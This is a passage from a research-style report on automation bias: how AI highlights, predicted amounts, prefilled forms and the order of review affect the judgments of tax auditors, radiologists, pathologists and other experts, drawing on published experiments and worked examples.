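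Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose auditors catch half of the frauds without a score, and the researcher wants a good chance of detecting a drop to 40% when they see a score. The researcher would need about 385 fraudulent files reviewed with the score and 385 without. If 15% of files contain a fraud, each group would need about 2,600 files in total. An analyst can judge a payment in about a minute, but a company audit takes far longer, so the test would probably have to use short extracts from real files.

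## Do highlighted areas draw attention from the rest of the file?

The main danger of highlighting is the error of omission, in which the auditor misses a problem that the model did not mark. An auditor who opens a wrongly marked account can see from the records that nothing is wrong, but nothing on the screen prompts the auditor to check an unmarked one.

Dratsch and colleagues tested suggested verdicts instead of highlights, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. These readers could at least compare the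 suggested rating with the image, whereas people reading a highlighted file have no suggestion to check in the areas left unhighlighted.

A count of all the problems found can hide the harm that highlighting does in unmarked areas, because extra finds in the marked areas may make up for the losses. A count of the problems missed in unmarked areas exaggerates the harm, because a model tends to overlook difficult problems that auditors would have missed anyway. The right test compares how often auditors find the same unmarked problems with and without the highlighting.

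### What readers made of a blank sheet

In a British trial of a computer-aided detection (CAD) program, an early kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the marks had no significant effect on how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they called back for tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when the program misses a cancer in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They picked 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers saw these cases with the program's marks and caught only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave them without marks to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

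| What the program did with the cancer | Caught without marks | Caught with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing in the case (9 cancers) | 46% | 21% |

Readers with the program missed 79% of the cancers in the bottom row, while readers without it missed 54%, so the marks can account for at most 25 points, and possibly less. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with marks also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the program should have helped. That nine-point difference could be due to chance. If it instead means that this group called back fewer women in general, subtracting it leaves a loss of 16 points in the bottom row and only four in the middle row.

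The middle row is more relevant to audits. A tax auditor who receives highlighted areas always has some marks in the file, and the overlooked error lies outside them. The strongest result in the experiment concerns cases with no marks, where readers seem to have taken the absence of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong.

They had reason to. The program had placed about two marks on the average case in earlier evaluations, so a case without any stood out. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers this. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

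Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching too early when they saw no marks. Or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the program had not marked it, even though its designers meant it only to point out areas, not to judge them.

CAD then spread widely in the United States. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. He blames both how radiologists read alongside the software and how hospitals evaluated and introduced it.

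### The mammography study of 2026

Modern AI is much better at finding cancers, but experienced readers still miss more of the ones it leaves unmarked. In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, 14 July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, and six weeks later read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

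The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers, missed the other 14, and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the healthy cases with false marks, the share that readers correctly left alone rose from 21% to 39%.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the second result to mean that radiologists handle false marks well. They did better than before, but they still called back about 61% of these healthy women. The AI's scores may have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which six of the ten readers marked a false suspicion without AI and only two did with it. The AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score can reassure a reader about the marked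 spot, so this does not isolate the effect of the highlight.

Both changes were also reductions in the number of women the readers called back. They all read without AI first, so something other than the AI, such as having seen the cases before, may have made them more reluctant to call anyone back. But Taib and colleagues found that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. A general reluctance would presumably have affected the other cases too, though it could have changed the readers' decisions without changing how they searched.

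Eye movements changed very little. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a case without marks, the difference is less than one fixation. That seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in detection by itself, unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have found the cancer. The other explanation from the CAD experiment, that readers see the spot but dismiss it, deserves at least as much attention.

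People can also look at something without noticing it. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, about 83% of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The scans had no AI marks, so concentrating on one task was enough to cause the misses. The paper suggests that software that marks every anomaly could reduce such misses, and the software may well do so for the anomalies it recognises.

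In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift of attention as an improvement. Their 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women and were more accurate with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers call "a more efficient search". According to RSNA, the radiological society that publishes *Radiology*, there was no evidence that AI changed the share of cancers detected. Looking less at the rest of the breast is harmful, though, when the AI has missed a cancer there.

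So the overall effect depends on how often the model misses. In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. If the 32-point fall applied to all 14, readers' detection rate for the marked cancers would have to rise by 17 points to offset it. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, a rise of 3.6 points would be enough. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors, used one company's system, and tested readers with little experience of AI, so their figures cannot be applied to everyday screening. A system that rarely misses also carries a risk. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. The CAD readers similarly failed to notice how much their program was missing.

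### The top of the list

A ranked list also affects where people look, even if nothing on it is highlighted. Police fingerprint systems search a database and give the examiner a list of candidate prints, with the most similar first. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), 23 examiners worked through 3,680 such lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

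The match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on it. False identifications were more common near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. The system's similarity scores for the matching prints made no difference. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) adds that the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. In that paper's own experiment, with 149 members of the public, randomly assigned scores did influence how similar two faces looked, so training may explain why scores didn't affect the examiners.

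Some fingerprint examiners want to hide the scores and shuffle the lists. They lose little by doing this if they have to compare all 15 prints anyway. But a tax auditor with 200 suspicious entries and time to check only 20 would lose most of the benefit of the ranking.

### From an X-ray to a ledger

None of these studies measured auditors. Direct evidence would require tracking which documents auditors open, or where they look, when a model has highlighted part of the file. The closest evidence in accounting comes from Seow's experiment, in which novices with a strict checklist missed more of the weaknesses that the checklist left out. The Austrian auditor who felt tempted to work through only the PACC points described the same risk but did not measure it.

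The comparison with radiology also breaks down because an auditor has far more material to examine. A radiologist can look over a whole mammogram in half a minute, so there is little excuse for neglecting part of it. An auditor always samples, because the whole file could not be read in a month. Alberdi and colleagues concede that even a radiologist may be acting rationally by relying on the absence of marks, and the argument is much stronger for an auditor.

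In the invented office, 100 files contain 60 errors in two flagged areas per file and 40 in the other eight. Suppose each hour spent on an area gives the auditor a 50% chance of finding any given error that remains there. The first hour on a flagged area then yields 0.15 errors on average, the second 0.075 and the third 0.0375, while the first hour on an unflagged area yields 0.025. The auditor should therefore spend three hours on each flagged area before opening any other, then an hour on each unflagged area before returning to the flagged ones.

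| Hours per file | Errors found: flagged areas only | Errors found: no flags, time spread evenly | Errors found: best use of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 30 | 53 |
| 14 | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| 30 | 60 | 88 | 91 |

An auditor with six hours is right to ignore all unflagged areas. With 14 hours, an auditor who ignores them finds no more errors than one who never saw the flags, and with 30 hours, misses about a third of the errors that could have been found. Real hours are less predictable, and the table doesn't include differences in the size of errors. An area with a low chance of error may still be worth checking early if the sums in it are large.

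### Telling neglect from good use of time

As the table suggests, researchers could distinguish a steered auditor from a sensible one by varying the time allowed. With more time, sensible auditors should start opening unmarked accounts, whereas steered auditors would keep digging in the marked ones or finish early. Researchers could also vary how accurate the marks are and tell the auditors the true accuracy. If the marks are barely better than chance, auditors have little reason to favour the marked areas, and those who still do are giving the marks too much weight.

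A more direct test would be to plant a warning sign in an account the model didn't highlight. Suppose the overview of a repairs account shows an invoice for work at the owner's home address. An auditor who hadn't seen the invoice could reasonably leave the account for last, but the invoice makes it one of the most suspicious in the file, regardless of the model's output. If auditors with highlights follow up the invoice less often than auditors without them under the same deadline, saving time is a poor explanation for the difference.

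Whether the auditor opened the account also matters. Audit software could log which documents each person opened and for how long, and the working papers would show what the auditor concluded. An error missed in an account that nobody opened may result from a reasonable choice about where to spend time. If the auditor read an invoice and cleared it, while colleagues without the highlights questioned the same invoice, the fault lies in the auditor's judgment rather than in how they divided their time.

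## Do predicted amounts pull the auditor's own figure?

When auditors read a predicted amount before making an estimate of their own, researchers can measure its pull by showing different figures to different groups and comparing the answers. The result is the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (average answer after the high figure − average answer after the low figure) ÷ (high figure − low figure)

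Suppose two groups of 50 tax auditors review the same restaurant file. The first group sees a predicted amount of €30,000 and settles on €42,000 on average. The second sees €70,000 and settles on €58,000 on average. Dividing the €16,000 difference between their answers by the €40,000 difference between the predictions gives an index of 0.4.

The last fifty auditors see no prediction, and their figures average €46,000. Compared with that average, the low prediction pulls figures down by €4,000 out of a possible €16,000, a quarter of the way to the predicted amount. The high prediction pulls them up by €12,000 out of a possible €24,000, or half the way. In this office, taxpayers would lose more from predictions that are too high than they would gain from predictions that are too low, which the index alone would not show.

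If auditors are randomly assigned to see one of the two figures, the index also estimates the average weight of advice. An auditor who would have answered *x* alone and gives the model's figure a weight of *w* will answer (1 − *w*) × *x* + *w* × the model's figure. The average *x* should be about the same in both groups, so the difference between their average answers should be about *w* times the difference between the two figures. Dividing the first difference by the second gives an estimate of *w*.

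Very different habits can produce the same average, though. An average index of 0.4 could mean that every auditor moved 40% of the way to the prediction, or that a quarter copied it and the rest moved 20% of the way (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4). Copying suggests a default effect, and an office could look for copying by counting the final figures that match the prediction exactly.

The index also depends on how extreme the anchors are. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a separate group answer without any anchor. They then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that both were plausible answers.

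### Numbers from people and past files

Research on anchoring in auditors began with *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981). According to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, Joyce and Biddle asked some auditors whether more or fewer than 10 per 1,000 clients of the largest accounting firms had significant fraud among their executives. They asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. All the auditors then gave their own estimates, and those who had read 10 gave estimates about a third as high as those who had read 200.

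If the averages had been 15 and 45 per 1,000, the index would be only 30 ÷ 190, or about 0.16. A number as extreme as 200 can triple people's estimates and still leave them far below it. A tax office would care about both measures, because a bill three times too high is a serious error even if the auditor moved only slightly toward an absurd prediction.

Judges have shown a stronger pull, as measured by the index. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months in the same case. This difference gives an index of about 0.36, the same as in the wheel experiment with African countries. The demands came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so the judges had little reason to defer to them.

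*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, combined 2,601 effects from the whole literature. On average, anchors shifted answers by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or measured something different from the question, and when people had an incentive to be accurate. A predicted amount shown to a tax auditor isn't random and is in euros, like the auditor's own figure, so the first two conditions don't apply.

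The taxpayer's own figure can be an anchor too. Kinney and Uecker (1982) found results consistent with anchoring when auditors compared a company's accounts with their own expectations. They noted the value of forming those expectations without considering the recorded amounts. A tax auditor may therefore face a low anchor in the return and a high one from the model. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025), people who saw a low and a high anchor gave answers in between, but the anchor they saw first had more influence. When a distracting task followed each anchor, this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If the result carries over to auditors, a predicted amount could influence them more when they see it before the return than when they see it afterwards.

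Information from past files can weaken anchoring if it gives auditors a reason to question the first number they saw. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked private and government auditors to estimate the error rate in a whole set of records. Adding last year's information seemed to weaken the anchoring, because the auditors became less confident that the error rate in their sample was an acceptable rate for the whole set.

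Knowing about anchoring may also help. Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, tested 85 auditors in Switzerland and found anchoring in their judgments. Auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them, and anchoring also varied with experience and firm size. But the researchers did not teach anyone about anchoring, and auditors who already know about it may be more careful in other ways, so the result doesn't show that training would work. The tasks were also much simpler than a real audit.

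#### When the number comes from the boss

When an office sends out a predicted amount, the amount carries some of the office's authority. Pike, Curtis and Chui studied a similar situation in three experiments published in 2025, in which auditors assessed a client's risks after learning a number their manager had in mind. In the first experiment, both experienced and inexperienced auditors shifted toward the manager's number, and the inexperienced ones shifted more.

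In the second experiment, inexperienced auditors first rated a set of risk factors, a step meant to make them think about the evidence before settling on a number. Their assessments of the client then came closer to those of experienced auditors who also had to answer to the manager.

However, those experienced auditors had themselves shifted toward the manager's number, so inexperienced auditors who matched them could still have been influenced by it. Experienced auditors who did not know anyone's view are a better comparison. In the third experiment, the inexperienced auditors' judgments were consistent with that group's when Pike and colleagues both prompted them to think and made them less accountable to the manager.

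So the predicted amounts influenced the auditors' own figures for at least two reasons. The auditors thought too little, and they wanted to agree with a superior. A tax office may reduce the effect of too little thought by having its auditors work through the risk factors first. The rest of the influence could remain as long as auditors believe their superiors expect a bill close to the prediction.

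### Last year's answer in this year's box

Many audit firms copy last year's ratings and evidence into this year's working papers, so auditors begin with a completed form. These entries come from people rather than a model, but a tax form prefilled with the predicted amount would create the same kind of default. In 2018, Bonner, Majors and Ritter found that auditors with prefilled forms were worse at noticing which risks had changed. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) replicated this finding and tested a remedy.

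The participants were 111 junior auditors with an average of 14 months' experience. They read the facts about a client and rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Compared with last year, eight risks had risen, six had fallen and five were unchanged. Half the auditors got a form with last year's ratings and evidence already filled in, and the other half got a blank one. Everyone could open last year's form in a separate file, so the difference between the groups comes mainly from the prefilled default rather than from anchoring.

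Bonner and Majors expected three reasons for keeping an old rating:

- **Implied approval:** auditors may think that a firm that fills in last year's rating accepts it as the answer when they are unsure.
- **Regret:** being wrong by leaving a rating alone may feel less bad than being wrong by changing it.
- **Effort:** a few facts are enough to justify the old rating, while a new one requires the auditor to compare the two years and then choose between, say, a 4 and a 5.

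Their remedy was short guidance that addressed all three. It told auditors that the firm's leaders wanted them to get the direction of each change right and not worry about the exact number. It also explained that raising a rating when the risk has risen makes the audit more likely to catch errors, and that lowering one when the risk has fallen saves hours. Earlier warnings to be sceptical and not simply rely on past audits had failed, partly, Bonner and Majors believe, because those warnings addressed only the implied approval.

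| Form | Changed risks rated in the right direction (of 14) | Unchanged risks given the same rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Blank | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.1 | 3.9 |

Without the guidance, auditors with prefilled forms caught 2.4 fewer of the changes than auditors with blank forms. With the guidance, the gap was 0.9, which could be due to chance. The guidance did not make auditors change ratings that should have stayed the same, and it helped those with blank forms leave such ratings alone.

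Bonner and Majors write that the guidance "fully attenuates" the harm, but the statistics don't support so strong a claim. The narrowing of the gap has a one-sided p-value of 0.063, which would double to about 0.13 in a two-sided test. The improvement among auditors with prefilled forms has stronger support, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006.

The guidance reduced the harm mainly among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep the old rating when unsure, and among those who cared less about accuracy. This fits the explanations based on implied approval and effort. Answers to the questions about regret predicted nothing, perhaps because those questions also measured worries about the budget and missing an error.

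The table also shows the benefit of a correct default. Auditors with prefilled forms got 91% of the unchanged risks right, compared with 63% for those with blank forms. On the changed risks, auditors with prefilled forms got 53% right, compared with 70% for those with blank forms. If these rates held for other clients, blank forms would produce more correct ratings only where more than about 62% of the risks had changed, as 74% had in the experiment. For a client with a quarter of its risks changed, auditors would get about 82% of the ratings right with prefilled forms and about 65% with blank ones. But a missed rise in risk may do far more harm than a needless change, so a firm could still prefer the blank form.

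The same reasoning applies to a predicted amount in a tax form. If the model is nearly always right, auditors who accept its figure will make few mistakes, but those mistakes will be in the cases where a human check matters most.

The remedy would be harder to transfer because a tax bill needs an exact figure, so an office cannot tell auditors to care only about the direction. Asking them first whether the tax owed is above or below the prediction might even backfire, since researchers often use this kind of question to produce anchoring.

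### Pathologists and a predicted percentage

The best measurements of how experts use a model's numerical estimate come from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. It is hard to judge by eye, partly because tumour cells can be much larger than the cells around them.

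The experts first estimated the percentages on their own. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI system's estimate, its markings of the cells it had detected, and example images that explained its reasoning. The system was real, and its results were accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

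The average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points with the AI. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Wrong advice changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice did the reverse in only 29.

These results are compatible because most improvements don't change the threshold count. If the true share is 40% and an expert moves from 70% to 50%, the error falls by 20 points but the verdict stays the same. A small move from 27% to 23% can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. An audit office could have the same problem if it opens criminal proceedings above a certain sum. A model might make its estimates of unpaid tax more accurate on average and still place more taxpayers on the wrong side of that sum.

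The 7% figure understates how often experts abandoned a correct verdict when the prediction was wrong, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the expert's first verdict was wrong or the prediction was right. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Some experts whose first estimate was close to 25% would have crossed that threshold on a second attempt anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

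To measure anchoring separately, Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so on average the experts relied on the AI's estimate almost as much as on their own.

The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They had evidently noticed some of the AI's mistakes, although bad advice still influenced them.

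The lack of an unaided second round also affects these weights. An expert whose first estimate was badly wrong would probably do better on a second try, even without help. Because the AI's figure also tends to be near the truth, that correction would look like a move toward the AI's figure. The figure's true influence may therefore be below 0.44, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 probably exaggerates how well the experts could tell good advice from bad.

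Under time pressure, the weight auditors gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Reversals from right to wrong were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. The estimates in those reversals were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each group are too few to conclude much about severity.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as the theory of technology dominance predicts, and so did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An auditor's confidence in a figure could therefore be misleading, because it may come partly from the figure being close to the model's.

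### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

An auditor may also receive a number to confirm rather than a prediction to weigh. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) with 2,784 people from an online panel, none of them recruited as auditors. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and had to say whether the figure above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

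The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The figures for the first three tables were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the usual £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, in which four of the figures were wrong.

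The extra work of typing in a value led participants to reject fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who didn't have to type in a value, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

This matters for tax offices because an auditor who rejects a predicted amount nearly always has to calculate another figure. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves effort by agreeing. In an audit, two people would then have to learn the same file, and that extra work could cost more than the bias does.

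The three early errors made no meaningful difference to later answers. Earlier research had found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but anyone who overlooked the errors here would have had no reason to trust the AI less. The bonus made no difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typing error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the definitions in the instructions, although they all had these definitions at the bottom of the screen. An auditor who checks a predicted amount may similarly spot a figure from the wrong year but miss one that depends on a misreading of tax law.

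People who were sceptical of AI did best, but the test favoured them. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, not far below the actual accuracy. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and if the system had been right 95% of the time, that habit could easily have made them the least accurate group.

The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without help. It shows which conditions make people accept more of an AI's errors, but not whether they would have made fewer errors without the AI.

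### How much of the pull is too much

The pull is excessive if the auditor gives the predicted amount more weight than the model's precision justifies. Only the pathology experiment comes close to allowing this comparison, and its experts showed little sign of relying too much on the AI on average.

The AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. If the two were about equally accurate, the best weight on the AI would be 0.5, even if their errors were correlated. The experts gave it 0.44 at most. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is more than the roughly 30% that people usually move toward advice, but it is less than the 50% their paper cites as rational for independent advice. The counts do not measure the size of the AI's errors, though, and a few very bad predictions would lower the best weight.

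Time pressure may also have justified some of the extra reliance. Without the AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 when they had to hurry. If the AI's typical error was always 13.6 points and unrelated to theirs, the best weight on the AI would rise from 0.5 to 0.56, using these averages in place of standard deviations. The weight the experts gave it rose by 0.07, about the same amount. An auditor who relies more on the model when hurried may be reasonably allowing for a hasty estimate, although the office might do better to allow more time.

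Predictions can have an acceptable effect on average and still do harm in individual cases. The experts gave some weight to predictions that were worse than their own estimates, and the auditors with prefilled forms kept ratings that the client's facts no longer supported. People can also give advice too little weight, as customs inspectors in Madagascar may have done when they moved only a small part of the way toward the recommended prices.

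Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a predicted amount pulls tax auditors' figures, or how much weight it should get. An office could measure the pull on closed cases by adding €5,000 to the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the auditors and subtracting €5,000 for the rest. If the two groups' average figures differed by €4,000, the index would be 0.4. If the prediction should get a weight of only 0.2, one that was €10,000 too high would add €4,000 to a taxpayer's bill, twice as much as it should.

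## Does reviewing the case before seeing the model's output help?

If an auditor estimates the unpaid tax before seeing the model's figure, that figure can't influence the first estimate. But the auditor may change the estimate after seeing the figure, so the final estimate could be better than, worse than or the same as it would have been if the auditor had seen the figure first.

### One file, four arrangements

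In an invented example, a model reviews the file of a small building firm, marks payroll and sales, and predicts €50,000 of unpaid tax. Payroll is in order, because wages are low only where the two owners do the work themselves. The sales figure is wrong because the firm leaves some jobs off the books, which is why it buys far more material than similar firms with the same sales. It owes €20,000 on those jobs. It owes another €10,000 because an owner booked the renovation of a private house to the repairs account, which the model did not mark. The correct total is therefore €30,000.

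| Arrangement | First step | Second step | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | Auditor reads the marks and the €50,000 | Auditor checks the marked areas | The same auditor |
| Full-scope review | Auditor reads the marks and the €50,000 | Auditor does a complete ordinary audit | The same auditor |
| Unguided review | Auditor audits the file and records a result | Office discloses the output, and auditor records any revision | The same auditor |
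| Separate judgments | Auditor and model each produce a result without the other's | Office compares the two results | A second auditor, if the results differ |

An auditor who sees the model's output first and is short of time checks payroll and sales, then closes the file without opening the repairs account. The auditor may well find the missing jobs, but may also write up wages that nobody paid. The office relies on the auditor to catch the model's mistakes, but people may correct even large ones only in part. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*, people who adjusted recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentile points moved them by only 9.6 on average.

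A full-scope review gets the auditor to open the repairs account, but the auditor still reads the payroll knowing that the model has marked it. Telling the auditor to disregard the mark might even backfire. Salisbury (2015) describes a study in which audit reviewers who heard that a client was extremely unpleasant called for much higher write-downs. The researchers attributed this to an "ironic rebound effect", in which trying to ignore a fact makes it more prominent in memory. The study did not test model output, so it only suggests that the same could happen here.

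In an unguided review, the auditor clears the payroll, finds the renovation and records €10,000. The auditor probably misses the unrecorded jobs, because the firm's own records are consistent. The office then discloses the model's output, and its comparison with similar firms gives the auditor a reason to recheck sales. If all goes well, the auditor adds €20,000, leaves the payroll alone and writes down the reason for the change. The weight of advice is then (30,000 − 10,000) ÷ (50,000 − 10,000) = 0.5. The review goes badly if the auditor starts to doubt the payroll, or defends the €10,000 without rechecking sales.

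When the auditor and the model judge a case separately, nobody has to admit a mistake. Suppose the auditor's result is €10,000, the model's is €50,000, and a second auditor reviews the file without seeing either. The second auditor has the same papers and will probably miss the unrecorded jobs too, so the two auditors would outvote the model on the one point where it used better information. A third amount, say €14,000, also wouldn't settle the dispute the way a third yes or no would, so the office would have to break the case into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payroll hides undeclared wages.

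### What people do once they see the output

Experiments on the order of review have mostly tested doctors, vets and lay people. The most quoted numbers come from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), in which 150 lay people judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two and wrong about the third.

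In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Most of this gap disappeared once both groups had seen the rating and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating first, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and three wrong ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three cases right at the same step, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the ratings first.

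Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Of the 74 who had judged first, ten ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose "medium". An auditor who had correctly cleared the payroll might similarly give way and write it up as a possible problem.

Numerical estimates can shift in the same way. The pathologists who judged percentages of tumour cells recorded their own estimates before seeing the model's, yet Rosbach and colleagues calculated an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning that the pathologists moved, on average, about halfway towards the model's estimate.

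In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's rarely changed them afterwards. Nineteen radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. Those eight changed just 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

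When the AI had flagged a finding, veterinary radiologists who saw the flags first reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The gap was 11 percentage points for findings that were not critical for the animal but only two points for critical findings, so the radiologists seem to have thought more independently when the stakes were higher.

None of this made much difference to accuracy, which was 91% with the flags first and 90% with the radiologist first. But answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%, so the results for the clearest findings are more informative:

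| Clearest findings | Right answers, flags first | Right answers, radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the flags first made radiologists do four points worse when the AI was wrong and two points better when it was right. Judging first would therefore improve results overall only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With only 19 radiologists, however, differences this small may be due to chance.

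*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger benefit. In the experiment, 199 lay participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that was correct on 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

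When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm. Over all the meals, accuracy was 57% with an obstacle and 56% without, which implies that the obstacles lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from each other. A short wait may therefore work as well as a recorded first decision, at least for a question that people can think over while looking at a photograph.

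Two experiments with doctors gave conflicting results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis and worst with no advice. Those who diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. This is the best evidence from trained professionals that an unguided review improves the final decision.

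However, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of 70 doctors by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no benefit from reviewing the case before seeing the AI's analysis. The doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that may be due to chance. The score with conventional resources was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who went first, a statistically significant difference.

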